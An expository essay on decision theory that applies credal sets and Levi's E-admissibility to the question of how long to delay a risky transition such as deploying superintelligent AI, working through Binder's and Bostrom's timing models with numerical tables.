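# Credal sets, E-admissibility and the range of permissible delays before a risky transition

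## When to make a risky transition, and why one probability gives one date

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcomes of its options are uncertain. One such choice is when to make a risky transition, a change that is dangerous to make but very valuable if it succeeds. Preparation makes the transition safer, but it takes years, and other dangers continue in the meantime. In the standard theory, an agent that assigns a single probability to each relevant possibility can work out one best date. Some theorists hold that evidence often supports only a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. An agent with a credal set may find that many dates are permissible.

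Suppose a heart disease kills 1 percent of patients each month, and surgery today kills 10 percent. In three months the surgeon will have learned a technique that cuts the surgical risk to 6 percent. A patient who has surgery now has a 90 percent chance of surviving. Waiting three months raises that chance to 0.97 × 0.94, or about 91 percent, so the patient should wait. If a fourth month would lower the surgical risk by only another half a point, the patient should not wait for it, because the risk of dying from the disease that month is a full point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a patient like this to describe humanity's position before it builds AI far more capable than any human.

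An agent chooses a delay, T, which is the number of years it waits before a risky transition. While it waits, it faces a yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes, called the background hazard, λ. The transition risk, r(T), is the chance that a transition made after T years ends in catastrophe. Waiting lowers this risk by a yearly proportional rate, α, called the rate of safety progress. The expected value of a delay is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The best delay is the one with the highest expected value.

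The two dangers behave differently over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks, which accumulate as long as a society stays vulnerable, from step risks, which spike around a single event. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the arithmetic for state risks. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once.

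### Binder's model

In 2021 Binder built what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model out of these quantities and nothing else. Binder's case was the deployment of a superintelligent system that could protect humanity from other threats or destroy it, though a new biological capability or a geoengineering scheme could pose the same problem. Success counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0. The assumption behind this is that a good outcome is worth so much that whatever happens during the wait hardly matters. Expected value is then just the chance of coming through. Society has to survive the wait, with probability exp(−λT), and then survive the transition, with probability 1 − r(T):

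V(T) = exp(−λT) × (1 − r(T))

If society waits a moment longer, the extra exposure shrinks V at the proportional rate λ. The extra safety raises 1 − r, and therefore V, at the proportional rate −r′/(1 − r), where r is the transition risk and r′ is its rate of change. Waiting increases V while the second rate exceeds the first, and stops increasing it when they are equal.

To get a date out of this, Binder assumes that λ is constant and that transition risk decays exponentially from its present level r₀, so r(T) = r₀ exp(−αT). Then −r′ is αr, and the two rates are equal when αr = λ(1 − r). Solving for r gives the risk at which society should stop waiting:

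r = λ/(λ + α)

Setting r₀ exp(−αT) equal to this threshold and taking logarithms gives the best delay:

T* = (1/α) ln(r₀(λ + α)/λ)

If the expression is negative, the risk is already below the threshold and the best delay is zero. There is never a second candidate, because αr only falls over time and λ(1 − r) only rises, so they can cross at most once.

In Binder's example, the background extinction rate is 0.1 percent a year (λ = 0.001) and the transition risk falls by a tenth each year (α = 0.1). The threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. It doesn't depend on the starting risk r₀, so a higher starting risk lengthens the wait without changing the risk society finally accepts. If r₀ is 0.2, the best delay is 10 × ln(20.2), or about 30 years. Society has an 80 percent chance of surviving if it makes the transition at once, and a 96.1 percent chance if it waits 30 years. The chance is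 95.4 percent at 20 years and 95.7 percent at 40, so missing the best date by a decade lowers it by less than one percentage point.

A constant hazard also limits how long it can make sense to wait. Even if waiting removed the transition risk completely, going at once would be better if the probability of surviving the wait were below 1 − r₀. With the figures above, that rules out any delay longer than about 223 years, however safety progress unfolds. In this model, a society that never makes the transition is certain to meet catastrophe eventually, so any transition attempt with some chance of success is better than waiting forever.

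Binder concluded that spreading a safety technique can backfire when some actors care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears destruction in a war faces a larger λ than humanity does. If λ is 1 percent a year, the acceptable transition risk rises from 1 percent to 9 percent, and the best delay when the risk starts at 20 percent falls from 30 years to 8. The technique may therefore bring the risk low enough for such a government to go ahead while it is still higher than humanity should accept.

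### Slow progress and fast progress both favour going early

The best delay does not grow steadily as safety progress slows down. In the table, λ stays at 0.001 and r₀ at 0.2, and only α changes.

| Rate of safety progress (α) | Best delay | Transition risk at that date | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 or less | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.005 | 36 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 0.012 | 80 years | 7.7% | 85% |
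| 0.05 | 46 years | 2.0% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 30 years | 1.0% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 0.2% | 99% |
| 1 | 5 years | 0.1% | 99% |

The rate of safety progress, α, enters the formula twice, with opposite effects on the best delay. A higher α shortens the wait by bringing the risk down to any given level sooner. It also lengthens the wait by lowering the threshold, the risk level at which to stop waiting, because each further year reduces the risk by more. When progress is very slow, the threshold is so high that today's risk already meets it, and the best delay is zero. The longest delays, about 80 years here, occur when progress is a little over 1 percent a year. The difference between α = 0.004 and α = 0.012 would be very hard to detect in any record of safety research, yet it moves the best delay from zero to about 80 years. Near the bottom of this range, waiting has little effect on safety.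 At α = 0.005, the 36-year wait raises the chance of surviving the transition by only a third of a percentage point.

### Counting the years of people now alive

Bostrom finds the same pattern with very different dates because he maximizes a different quantity, the expected years of life of existing people. He takes a person-affecting view, on which only their interests count. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a launch of superintelligence succeeds, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives more expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

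To turn this into a question of timing, write m₀ for the yearly chance of dying before the transition (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ for the chance after a success (1/1,400). The expected years of life are

E(T) = (1 − exp(−m₀T))/m₀ + exp(−m₀T) × (1 − r₀ exp(−αT))/m₁

The first term is life lived during the wait, and the second is life after a successful launch, for those who reach it. Setting the derivative to zero gives an acceptable risk of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + α). This is nearly Binder's threshold, with m₀ in place of λ. The small correction, m₁, appears because years lived during the wait now have some value.

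So almost the whole difference between the two models is the hazard. Binder counts the extinction of humanity, at 0.1 percent a year in the example, while Bostrom counts each person's death from any cause, at 2.5 percent a year. With progress of 10 percent a year, switching from Binder's hazard to Bostrom's raises the acceptable risk from about 1 percent to about 19 percent. For a starting risk of 20 percent, it shortens the best delay from roughly 30 years to 8 months.

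Bostrom then varies the valuation. He adds a 3 percent annual discount rate, then supposes that life after a success is twice as good as life now, then counts each extra year for somewhat less than the one before. The best delays below all assume safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| What counts | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 0 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
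| Years, discounted at 3% | 0 | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.8 years |
| The same, with later life twice as good | 0 | 0 | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 13.2 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 0 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the centuries that success would bring, while the next few decades keep most of theirs. A higher quality of life in those centuries shortens the wait.

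Other rates of progress spread the dates much further. Without discounting, the finite delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* range from zero to 58 years. The longest is for a 99 percent starting risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, and a 3 percent discount rate lengthens that delay to 825 years. If the starting risk is 99 percent and there is no progress, it is best never to launch. (The table mistakenly lists 14.3 years for a 95 percent starting risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but a reader who re-coded the model noticed that the formula gives 31.4.) Most of the finite undiscounted delays are under ten years, and Bostrom regards long waits as exceptions that require both a very high starting risk and progress within a fairly narrow range of slow rates.

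### From a date to a policy

Bostrom's later models drop the simplifying assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system, and then to bring diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios the system is already available, and its risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for the five years after that, and at 2 percent from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows, so the dates depend on Bostrom's guesses about when that will happen.

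The last model adds tests. The starting risk is unknown, and Bostrom gives equal probability to seven possible values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system whose current risk is r fails the test with probability r. After each result, the decision-maker updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or keep working.

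A fixed date is now a poor plan because it ignores the test results. In the scenario just described, the best policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing raised expected utility in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. In one scenario, it brought the average launch forward by two years and slightly increased the risk at launch, because systems that kept passing did not have to wait for the rest. Bostrom concludes that an agent who expects such evidence should leave the date open and choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible result.

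Such a policy still depends on a single probability distribution. The equal weights on the seven risk levels, the schedule of progress and the reliability of the tests are all assumptions. Someone who started with different weights would launch after different test results.

### Disagreement about values and disagreement about probabilities

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper does not dispute his probabilities. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees that a successful launch would offer excellent prospects for longer life. He objects that the calculation counts only the well-being of people now alive, though many of them also care about future generations, and that it leaves out consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, and wrote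 that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

The reader who found the misprint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also asked what would happen if existing people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and progress of 10 percent a year, that lengthened the delay from 8 months to 11 years. Binder's model, in which only humanity's survival counts, gives about 30 years for the same risk and rate of progress. Three people could accept all of these estimates, along with a 0.1 percent extinction hazard and a 2.5 percent death rate, and still choose dates up to three decades apart because their values differ.

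That kind of disagreement calls for an argument about ethics, and more evidence about safety research would not end it. But people with the same values can also disagree. Two people who both care only about humanity's survival will choose transition dates 80 years apart if one puts α at 0.004 and the other at 0.012. The credal set problem is of this second kind, and it is clearest when values are held fixed.

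Uncertainty about α does not by itself prevent an agent from finding a single best date. With λ = 0.001 and r₀ = 0.2 as before, a society that knew safety progress was slow (α = 0.02) would wait 72 years, and one that knew it was fast (α = 0.5) would wait 9. A society that gives each of these two cases a probability of one half can average V(T) over them, and the average has a single peak, at 37 years. Uncertainty about λ can produce an average with two peaks, but the higher one still gives the best date unless they are exactly equal in height.

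But the date depends on the weights. If slow progress has a probability of 90 percent, the best delay is 66 years, and if it has a probability of 10 percent, the best delay is about 10 years. To choose between these delays, society needs a reason to prefer one weight to another, and it may have none. Gan, who studies proposals to slow AI development, describes the productivity of safety research as a number "that nobody knows", and points out that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. He uses his model to find which rules would work as promised at every productivity that a regulator cannot rule out, without putting weights on the possible values. The background hazard and the starting risk are hardly better known. How should an agent choose a delay when no single distribution for λ, α and r₀ is justified?

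## Sets of probabilities: what they represent and whether to use them

An agent in this position can keep every distribution that its evidence and judgment do not rule out, and evaluate its options with each of them. These distributions make up its credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee. Each member has complete, precise opinions, and the agent's opinions are whatever the members agree on. For example, the agent thinks slow safety progress is more likely than fast if every member thinks so, and has no view on the matter if they disagree.

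Formally, a distribution p assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of λ, α and r₀, and a credal set P is a non-empty set of such distributions. Each p in P gives every delay an expected value:

V_p(T) = E_p[exp(−λT) × (1 − r₀ exp(−αT))]

Here E_p is the average over the combinations, weighted by p. Each distribution p gives one curve of value against delay, so an agent with a credal set has a family of curves. In the earlier case, λ is 0.001, r₀ is 0.2, and α is either 0.02 (slow) or 0.5 (fast), so the probability of slow progress, w, fixes the whole distribution. An agent that cannot rule out any w between 0.1 and 0.9 has one curve for each w in that range, and the curves peak at delays ranging from about 10 to about 66 years.

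### Suspended judgment between distributions

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the main interpretation of credal sets from 1974 on. He opposed what he called strict Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent must use exactly one probability function to calculate expected values in each decision. Levi thought an agent could suspend judgment among several probability functions.

A credal set contains the probability functions that an agent permits for weighing options. In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) explains that these functions are neither true nor false, so none of them is the correct one. Suspending judgment among them therefore differs from the usual case, in which someone does not know which of several claims is true.

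Strict Bayesians also use sets of distributions, but to list the possible values of a single precise probability that the agent cannot see clearly. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, describes this reading with the statistician I. J. Good's metaphor of a black box that holds the probability. Sensitivity analyses usually use sets this way. An analyst recalculates the best delay for a range of inputs to see how much it depends on a number that is not yet known precisely. Levi calls such a probability imprecise. He calls the agent's state indeterminate when several distributions are permissible, which can happen even if the agent knows its own judgments perfectly.

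Choices can reveal the difference. Levi uses an urn described by Daniel Ellsberg, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent chooses between $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and $100 if it is black. In a separate decision, the agent chooses between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Let b be the probability of black. Red is better than black exactly when b is below 1/3. "Red or yellow" has probability 1 − b and "black or yellow" has probability 2/3, so "red or yellow" is better under the same condition. No single value of b therefore fits an agent that strictly prefers red in the first decision and "black or yellow" in the second.

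A strict Bayesian who is unsure of b must still avoid that pattern. Levi (1999) points out in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* that such an agent must make choices that all fit one probability, even if it has not worked out which. An agent that permits every b from 0 to 2/3 does not have to do this, because each of the four bets is best under some permissible value and the agent may use different values for different decisions.

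### Why not assign probabilities to the members?

Treating the members of the set as hypotheses and assigning each a probability reduces the set to a single distribution. Levi illustrates this with a tennis match. Miss Julie is torn between a probability of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1 that the first player will win. If she gives the 0.9 distribution a probability of x, the laws of probability give her a single probability of 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) for a win, which she should use for every bet. She is then no longer torn between the two. If she is unsure about x but has a probability distribution over it, averaging over that distribution also gives a single number.

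An agent can still assign probabilities to facts it does not know. The bias of a coin is such a fact, and so is the rate of safety progress. What Levi rules out is a further layer of probabilities over the agent's own permissible distributions. If the agent gives equal weight to "slow progress has a probability of 90 percent" and "slow progress has a probability of 10 percent", it ends up with 50 percent and a best delay of 37 years, as if it had never been in doubt. (Some theories instead grade the members by reliability, without treating the grades as probabilities.)

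### Why separate intervals are not enough

A credal set also contains more information than a separate interval for each quantity. Suppose an agent believes that the same burst of technology would speed up safety research and raise background risk. It considers two cases possible, a slow one with λ = 0.001 and α = 0.02 and a fast one with λ = 0.01 and α = 0.5. If the starting risk is 0.2, the best delay is 72 years in the slow case and just under 5 years in the fast one. No weighting of the two cases makes an immediate transition best.

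Suppose the agent records only that λ lies between 0.001 and 0.01 and that α lies between 0.02 and 0.5. These intervals also allow a high hazard with slow progress, a combination for which the best delay is zero. The agent has rejected that combination, but the intervals don't exclude it. Levi favours sets over upper and lower probabilities partly because sets preserve such distinctions.

### Must the set include every weighted average?

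Levi requires a credal set to be convex. If it contains two distributions p and q, it must also contain every weighted average wp + (1 − w)q, for w between 0 and 1. These averages give probability only to rates of progress that already have some under p or q. For example, averaging "α is certainly 0.02" and "α is certainly 0.5" divides the probability between those two rates and gives none to the rates in between.

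His reason is that an agent who has suspended judgment should not rule out in advance any way of resolving the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his remark that weighted averages "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". According to the same entry, he never clearly explains why these averages, and only these, should count as resolutions.

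Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane do not require a credal set to be convex. One reason is that averaging distributions can destroy a judgment of independence that they all share. Suppose one distribution gives a high hazard and fast progress a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and the two are independent in both distributions. The probability of a high hazard and fast progress together is then 0.81 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The equal average gives 0.5 to each and 0.41 to both together, so learning that the hazard is high raises the probability of fast progress from 0.5 to 0.82. Convexity would require an agent that was sure the two were independent to permit this average as well.

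They also showed that choices among three or more options can distinguish a set from the larger set that includes its averages, so the requirement makes a practical difference. If the agent permits only certainty of slow progress and certainty of fast progress, only delays of 72 and 9 years are best under some member of the set. If it also permits averages of the two, a delay of 37 years is best under one of them.

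Levi's requirement is easy to accept when only α is uncertain, because only odd evidence would rule out a weight of 0.5 while leaving 0.1 and 0.9 open. The case for it is much weaker when several quantities are uncertain and the agent has good grounds for thinking some of them are unrelated.

### The case for using a set

The argument for using a credal set to time a risky transition has four premises:

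1. The evidence about λ, α and r₀ does not single out one probability distribution.
2. No general principle of rationality singles one out either.
3. An agent that adopts one anyway takes on opinions that its evidence does not support, so its choice is arbitrary.
4. An agent should suspend judgment rather than adopt arbitrary opinions.

It follows that the agent should keep all the distributions it cannot rule out.

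Not knowing α would not be enough to establish the claim about evidence. In one version of Levi's tennis case, Miss Julie knows nothing about the two players except that a random process assigned their abilities and favoured neither. She should then give each player a probability of one half, because she knows the chances. The same reasoning would apply to α only if someone knew the process that generates rates of safety progress and how often it yields each one. An unprecedented transition has no such record. Evidence may still rule out many rates, such as one so high that the risk would vanish in a week.

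The best-known principle that could fill the gap is the principle of indifference, under which an agent spreads probability evenly over possibilities when it has no reason to favour any. But the result depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. Suppose α could be anything from 0.02 to 0.5. If the agent spreads probability evenly over α, there is a one in six chance that α is below 0.1. But the agent could equally describe progress by the time the transition risk takes to halve, which would be between about 1.4 and 35 years. If it spreads probability evenly over that time, the chance that α is below 0.1 is five in six. With λ and r₀ as before, the best delay is about 20 years on the first description and about 48 on the second, and nothing in the evidence makes either description the right one.

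Some philosophers accept this and still want a single distribution. Richard Jeffrey agreed with much of Levi's account of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he was willing to adopt a uniform distribution as a precise description of his own uncertainty. Others, whom Levi calls personalists, think a rational agent may adopt any coherent distribution. They can grant that the choice is arbitrary but deny that this is a fault.

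Levi replies that a refusal to name a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant one. James Joyce likewise holds that the proper response to incomplete or ambiguous evidence is to refrain from precise probabilities. Elga quotes this passage from Joyce in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and then argues against it. Levi's *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* adds an argument about how people change their minds. Suppose one adviser starts with a 90 percent probability of slow progress and another with 10 percent. To examine the dispute without assuming the answer, each must be able to adopt a state of opinion that rules out neither starting point. Strict Bayesianism allows only precise opinions, so it offers no such state.

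That argument supports being able to suspend judgment, but it does not show that an agent must remain in suspense. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that an agent with an imprecise state can rationally move to a precise one without new evidence, but never the reverse. (Levi's advisers open their minds in response to a serious challenge, so their move is not arbitrary in the relevant sense.) If the paper is right, the fourth premise is too strong, and the argument would show only that an agent may use a credal set. The problem of delay would still arise, because an agent that uses a credal set needs some way to choose a date with it.

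### Are the edges of the set arbitrary too?

Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that credal sets suffer from the problem they are supposed to solve, because they too require more precision than the evidence supports. She borrows an example from Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No single number seems right for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But if the answer is instead the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, nothing in the evidence seems to favour that interval over one that ends at 0.80001.

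Carr considers three ways out for a defender of sets:

- **Several sets are permissible.** A defender of precise probabilities can then say the same about precise probabilities, so sets have no advantage. There would also have to be a sharp line between permissible and impermissible sets.
- **The interval runs from 0 to 1 unless the agent knows the chances.** People almost never know the chances, so almost every uncertain opinion would be completely open. Yet people can reasonably think one hypothesis likelier than another without knowing any chances.
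- **The edges are vague.** Some distributions fit the evidence better than others, so they should get more weight. But then, Carr argues, the weights are just the agent's probabilities for claims about which distribution is rational. The agent can average with them and is back to a precise probability.

She proposes that murky evidence calls for precise probabilities together with uncertainty about whether they are the rational ones. Levi's objection to probabilities over distributions does not rule this out, because "this distribution is the rational one to have" is a claim that can be true or false, so an agent can assign it a probability.

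A defender of sets can reply that vagueness about where the range ends is a different kind of problem from having no reason to pick one value within it. Any formal model of a vague opinion has to draw a line somewhere, and nobody has to believe that the line is exact. But picking one weight from the middle of the range requires a further opinion that none of the agent's reasons support. The agent could instead weight the members of the set by how well they fit the evidence, but the considerations that conflict about w will often conflict about those weights too.

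Carr's objection is serious for delays near the ends of the permissible range and much less so for those well inside it. Suppose the set allows weights on slow progress from 0.1 to 0.9. A 30-year delay is best under a weight of about 0.43, and small changes to these limits would not affect that. A 67-year delay is best under no weight in the set, but it would be best under one if the upper limit were 0.91. A decision about a 67-year delay should not depend on a difference of 0.01 in the upper limit.

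Carr's alternative does not remove the arbitrariness either. On the conservative version she describes, an agent acts on the probability it has, however unsure it is that this probability is rational. Carr deliberately does not say which precise probability that should be, because she thinks the agent should withhold judgment about it. But a society that adopts her view still needs a value for w before it can calculate a date.

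### If someone demands a number

Another objection is that anyone can name a number when pressed hard enough, and that we could use that number as their probability. Even someone who claims to have no view about w will eventually say "0.6, I suppose".

One answer is that a forced guess shows only which number a person would give if they had to give one, not that they believe it or that their reasons support 0.6 better than 0.4. The guess may still be evidence. An agent can update every distribution in its set on the fact that its hunch is 0.6, which may narrow the set. The set narrows to a single distribution only if the agent has a precise view of how reliable the hunch is.

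Defenders of best guesses point out that people who give precise probabilities for political events do better than chance. That is a good reason to trust such forecasters on similar questions, where their answers can be scored against what happens. No one has a comparable record on the rate of safety progress before an unprecedented transition. Hunches about that rate could be slightly better than chance, or a shared bias could make them systematically wrong. To rely on its guess, the agent would need to know how far forecasting skill carries over to this question, and the forecasting record doesn't show that.

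A related objection, that every choice reveals a precise probability anyway, overlooks other reasons for the choice. A society that waits 37 years acts as it would if it gave slow progress a probability of one half, but it may have chosen 37 years because a treaty expires then. And although any single choice fits some probability, a series of choices may fit none, as with the bets on Ellsberg's urn.

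Some theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximized expected value with a single probability function. These theorems generally assume that the agent can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone who suspends judgment about w rejects that assumption, so the theorems cannot settle the dispute. Elga's argument against sets instead concerns agents who pass up a sure gain over a series of bets.

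### Writing the set down

To use a credal set over λ, α and r₀, an agent has to specify which distributions belong to it. The usual way is to state conditions and include every distribution that meets them all. An agent might require, for example, that

- λ certainly lies between 0.0005 and 0.002;
- α certainly lies between 0.02 and 0.5, and the probability that it is below 0.1 is at least 0.3 and at most 0.7;
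- the average value of r₀ is at least 0.1 and at most 0.3.

Each condition limits a probability or an expected value. If two distributions satisfy such a limit, so does any weighted average of them, which makes the set convex. Requiring λ and α to be independent is not a limit of this kind and would generally make the set non-convex. Without that requirement, the set includes distributions on which λ and α are closely related, so an agent with views about their relationship should state them.

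The agent must then calculate the value of each delay for every combination of λ, α and r₀, and average those values. Averaging λ, α and r₀ first gives wrong answers. If α is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.5, its average is 0.26, and putting 0.26 into Binder's formula gives a best delay of 15 years. Averaging the values of V(T) gives the correct answer, 37 years, because most of the benefit of a long wait comes from the slow case, where α is 0.02.

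For a fixed delay, V_p(T) is a weighted average, so with two rates its highest and lowest values occur at the two ends of the range of weights. If the probability of slow progress lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the chance of coming through after a 37-year wait ranges from about 88 to 95 percent.

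## E-admissibility and the delays it permits

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for deciding which delays are acceptable. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) names three main candidates: E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin. E-admissibility, Levi's rule, stays closest to ordinary expected value. An agent with one distribution chooses an option with the highest expected value under it, and Levi's rule extends this to a credal set by requiring that the chosen option have the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

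Let D be the set of available delays and P the credal set. A delay T in D is E-admissible if

there is a p in P such that V_p(T) ≥ V_p(T′) for every T′ in D.

The same p must make T at least as good as every rival; beating different rivals under different distributions isn't enough. A delay that fails this test is nowhere-optimal. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the same rule as finding the best options under each distribution and then pooling them. If the credal set has only one member, the rule is to maximize expected value.

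Levi defends the rule by comparing it with a rule about belief. Just as nobody should judge a claim true after ruling it out as impossible, nobody should treat an option as fit to choose if no permissible way of calculating expected value ranks it highest. An agent that has not ruled out a distribution has no grounds based on expected value for ruling out the option that is best under that distribution.

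### A safe option that is never best

Levi illustrates the rule with a bet on two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The agent can take either of two gambles or decline both.

| Option | First hypothesis true | Second hypothesis true |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | win $55 | lose $45 |
| Second gamble | lose $45 | win $55 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

Let q be the probability of the first hypothesis, and suppose that the agent can't rule out any value of q from 0 to 1. The first gamble is worth 100q − 45 dollars and the second is worth 55 − 100q. If q is one half, each is worth $5. At any other value of q, one of them is worth more than $5. Declining is always worth nothing, so it is nowhere-optimal. Levi's agent may take either gamble but may not decline, even though declining is the only option that cannot lose money. (A rule that looks only at the worst case would choose to decline.)

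Small changes in the payoffs can reverse this. In Levi's second version, each gamble wins $45 or loses $55. Their expected values are then 100q − 55 and 45 − 100q, which are both negative when q is between 0.45 and 0.55. Declining is best in that interval, so all three options are E-admissible.

Whether an option is permissible also depends on what else is available. If the second gamble is removed from the first version, declining is best whenever q is below 0.45, so the agent may decline. By the same reasoning, it may decline if the second gamble is the only alternative, but it is not permitted to decline when both gambles are available.

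Many economists regard this pattern as inconsistent because they think an option acceptable against each rival separately should be acceptable against all of them together. That is right for an agent with a single q, but Levi's agent doesn't have one. Declining is at least as good as the first gamble if q is 0.45 or less, and at least as good as the second if q is 0.55 or more. No value of q meets both conditions, but an agent that declines in one of the two-way choices has not committed itself to any particular q.

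Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, restates the rule in terms of norms. E-admissible options are permitted and all others are prohibited. An option is obligatory if it is the only E-admissible one. All three verdicts are relative to the menu of available options.

### The progress example

In the progress example, only the rate of safety progress is uncertain. The background hazard λ is 0.002 a year and the starting risk r₀ is 0.2. The rate α could be anything from 0.005 to 0.3, and the credal set contains every distribution that keeps α within those limits. For a known α, Binder's formula gives the best delay as

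T* = (1/α) ln(0.2 + 100α)

or zero if this is negative, which happens when α is below 0.008.

| Rate of safety progress (α) | Best delay | Chance of coming through at that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 18.2 years | 80.3% |
| 0.023 | 39.8 years | 85% |
| 0.05 | 33.0 years | 90% |
| 0.1 | 23.2 years | 93.6% |
| 0.3 | 11.4 years | 97.1% |

The best delay rises smoothly from zero at α = 0.008 to a peak of 39.8 years near α = 0.023, then declines to 11.4 years at the upper end of the interval. Every delay from 0 to 39.8 years is therefore best for some rate in the interval, which makes it E-admissible. An analyst who tried only the two ends of the interval would get delays of 0 and 11.4 years and might report that much narrower range.

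If a distribution spreads its probability over several rates, its best delay cannot exceed the longest of the delays that are best for each rate separately. For any known α, the value curve in Binder's model is single-peaked, meaning that it rises until one delay and falls from then on (a curve that falls from the start has its peak at zero). Let m be the shortest of the separate best delays and M the longest. Every curve rises before m and falls after M, so any weighted average of the curves does too. The average must therefore have its highest point somewhere from m to M, whatever the weights are.

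So the permitted range in the progress example is exactly 0 to 39.8 years. The proof also shows that if α could only be 0.005 or 0.3, the best delay would lie between 0 and 11.4 years, however the agent weighted them. Delays from 11.4 to 39.8 years are permissible only because the agent also considers intermediate rates possible.

Evidence can shrink the range of permissible delays. Troffaes notes that a smaller credal set never permits more options under this rule, provided the available options stay the same. If the agent learns that α is at least 0.05, the permitted range becomes 11.4 to 33 years. The best delay peaks at a lower α, so it falls steadily as α rises above 0.05. The agent may no longer go at once or wait nearly 40 years.

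The agent can get a similar result without ruling out any rates. The original credal set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single rate, and a 39.8-year wait is best only for an agent that is sure α is about 0.023. If the agent keeps the whole interval from 0.005 to 0.3 but thinks there is at least a one in four chance that α is 0.1 or more, the permitted range is about 9 to 33 years. Even if the remaining probability is all on the slowest rate, the chance of fast progress is enough to justify waiting nine years.

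### The two-world example

The permitted range can also break in two. In the two-world example, the agent doesn't know whether it lives in world H, where waiting is deadly, or in world S, where haste is. In H, the background hazard is 0.2 a year and the transition risk is 10 percent, however long the preparation. In S, the background hazard is only 0.001 a year, but an immediate transition would fail four times out of five. The transition risk in S falls by 5 percent a year. The chances of coming through are

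V_H(T) = 0.9 exp(−0.2T)

V_S(T) = exp(−0.001T) × (1 − 0.8 exp(−0.05T))

In H, the best delay is zero. In S, Binder's formula gives a best delay of 20 × ln(40.8), or 74.2 years. Let w be the probability of H. The credal set allows every w from 0 to 1, and the value of a delay T is wV_H(T) + (1 − w)V_S(T).

Going at once has a value of 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w). Waiting 74 years is almost certainly fatal in H and succeeds 91 percent of the time in S, so its value is about 0.91(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 0.441.

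| Delay | Chance in H | Chance in S | Chance overall if w = 0.441 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 51% |
| 5 years | 33% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 years | 12% | 51% | 34% |
| 20 years | 2% | 69% | 39% |
| 40 years | less than 0.1% | 86% | 48% |
| 74 years | less than 0.1% | 91% | 51% |

A 74-year wait is best if w is below 0.441, and going at once is best if w is above it. As w rises from 0 to 0.441, the best long delay shortens by only about ten hours. No weight makes an intermediate delay, such as 10, 20 or 40 years, best, so someone who played safe by splitting the difference between the two permissible delays would choose one that is not optimal for any weight.

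### Why the middle drops out

Half of the chance of success in H is gone after three and a half years of waiting, while it takes 12 years to get half of the benefit of waiting in S. A society that stops waiting after 10 years has therefore lost most of the chance of success in H and gained less than half of the benefit in S.

Each further year in H brings a loss about 18 percent smaller than the last, because there is less left to lose. The gain from each further year in S shrinks by only about 5 percent a year at first. For about 68 years, the gain from waiting another year therefore grows relative to the loss. A society with good reason to start waiting has even better reason to continue until the benefits in S are nearly exhausted.

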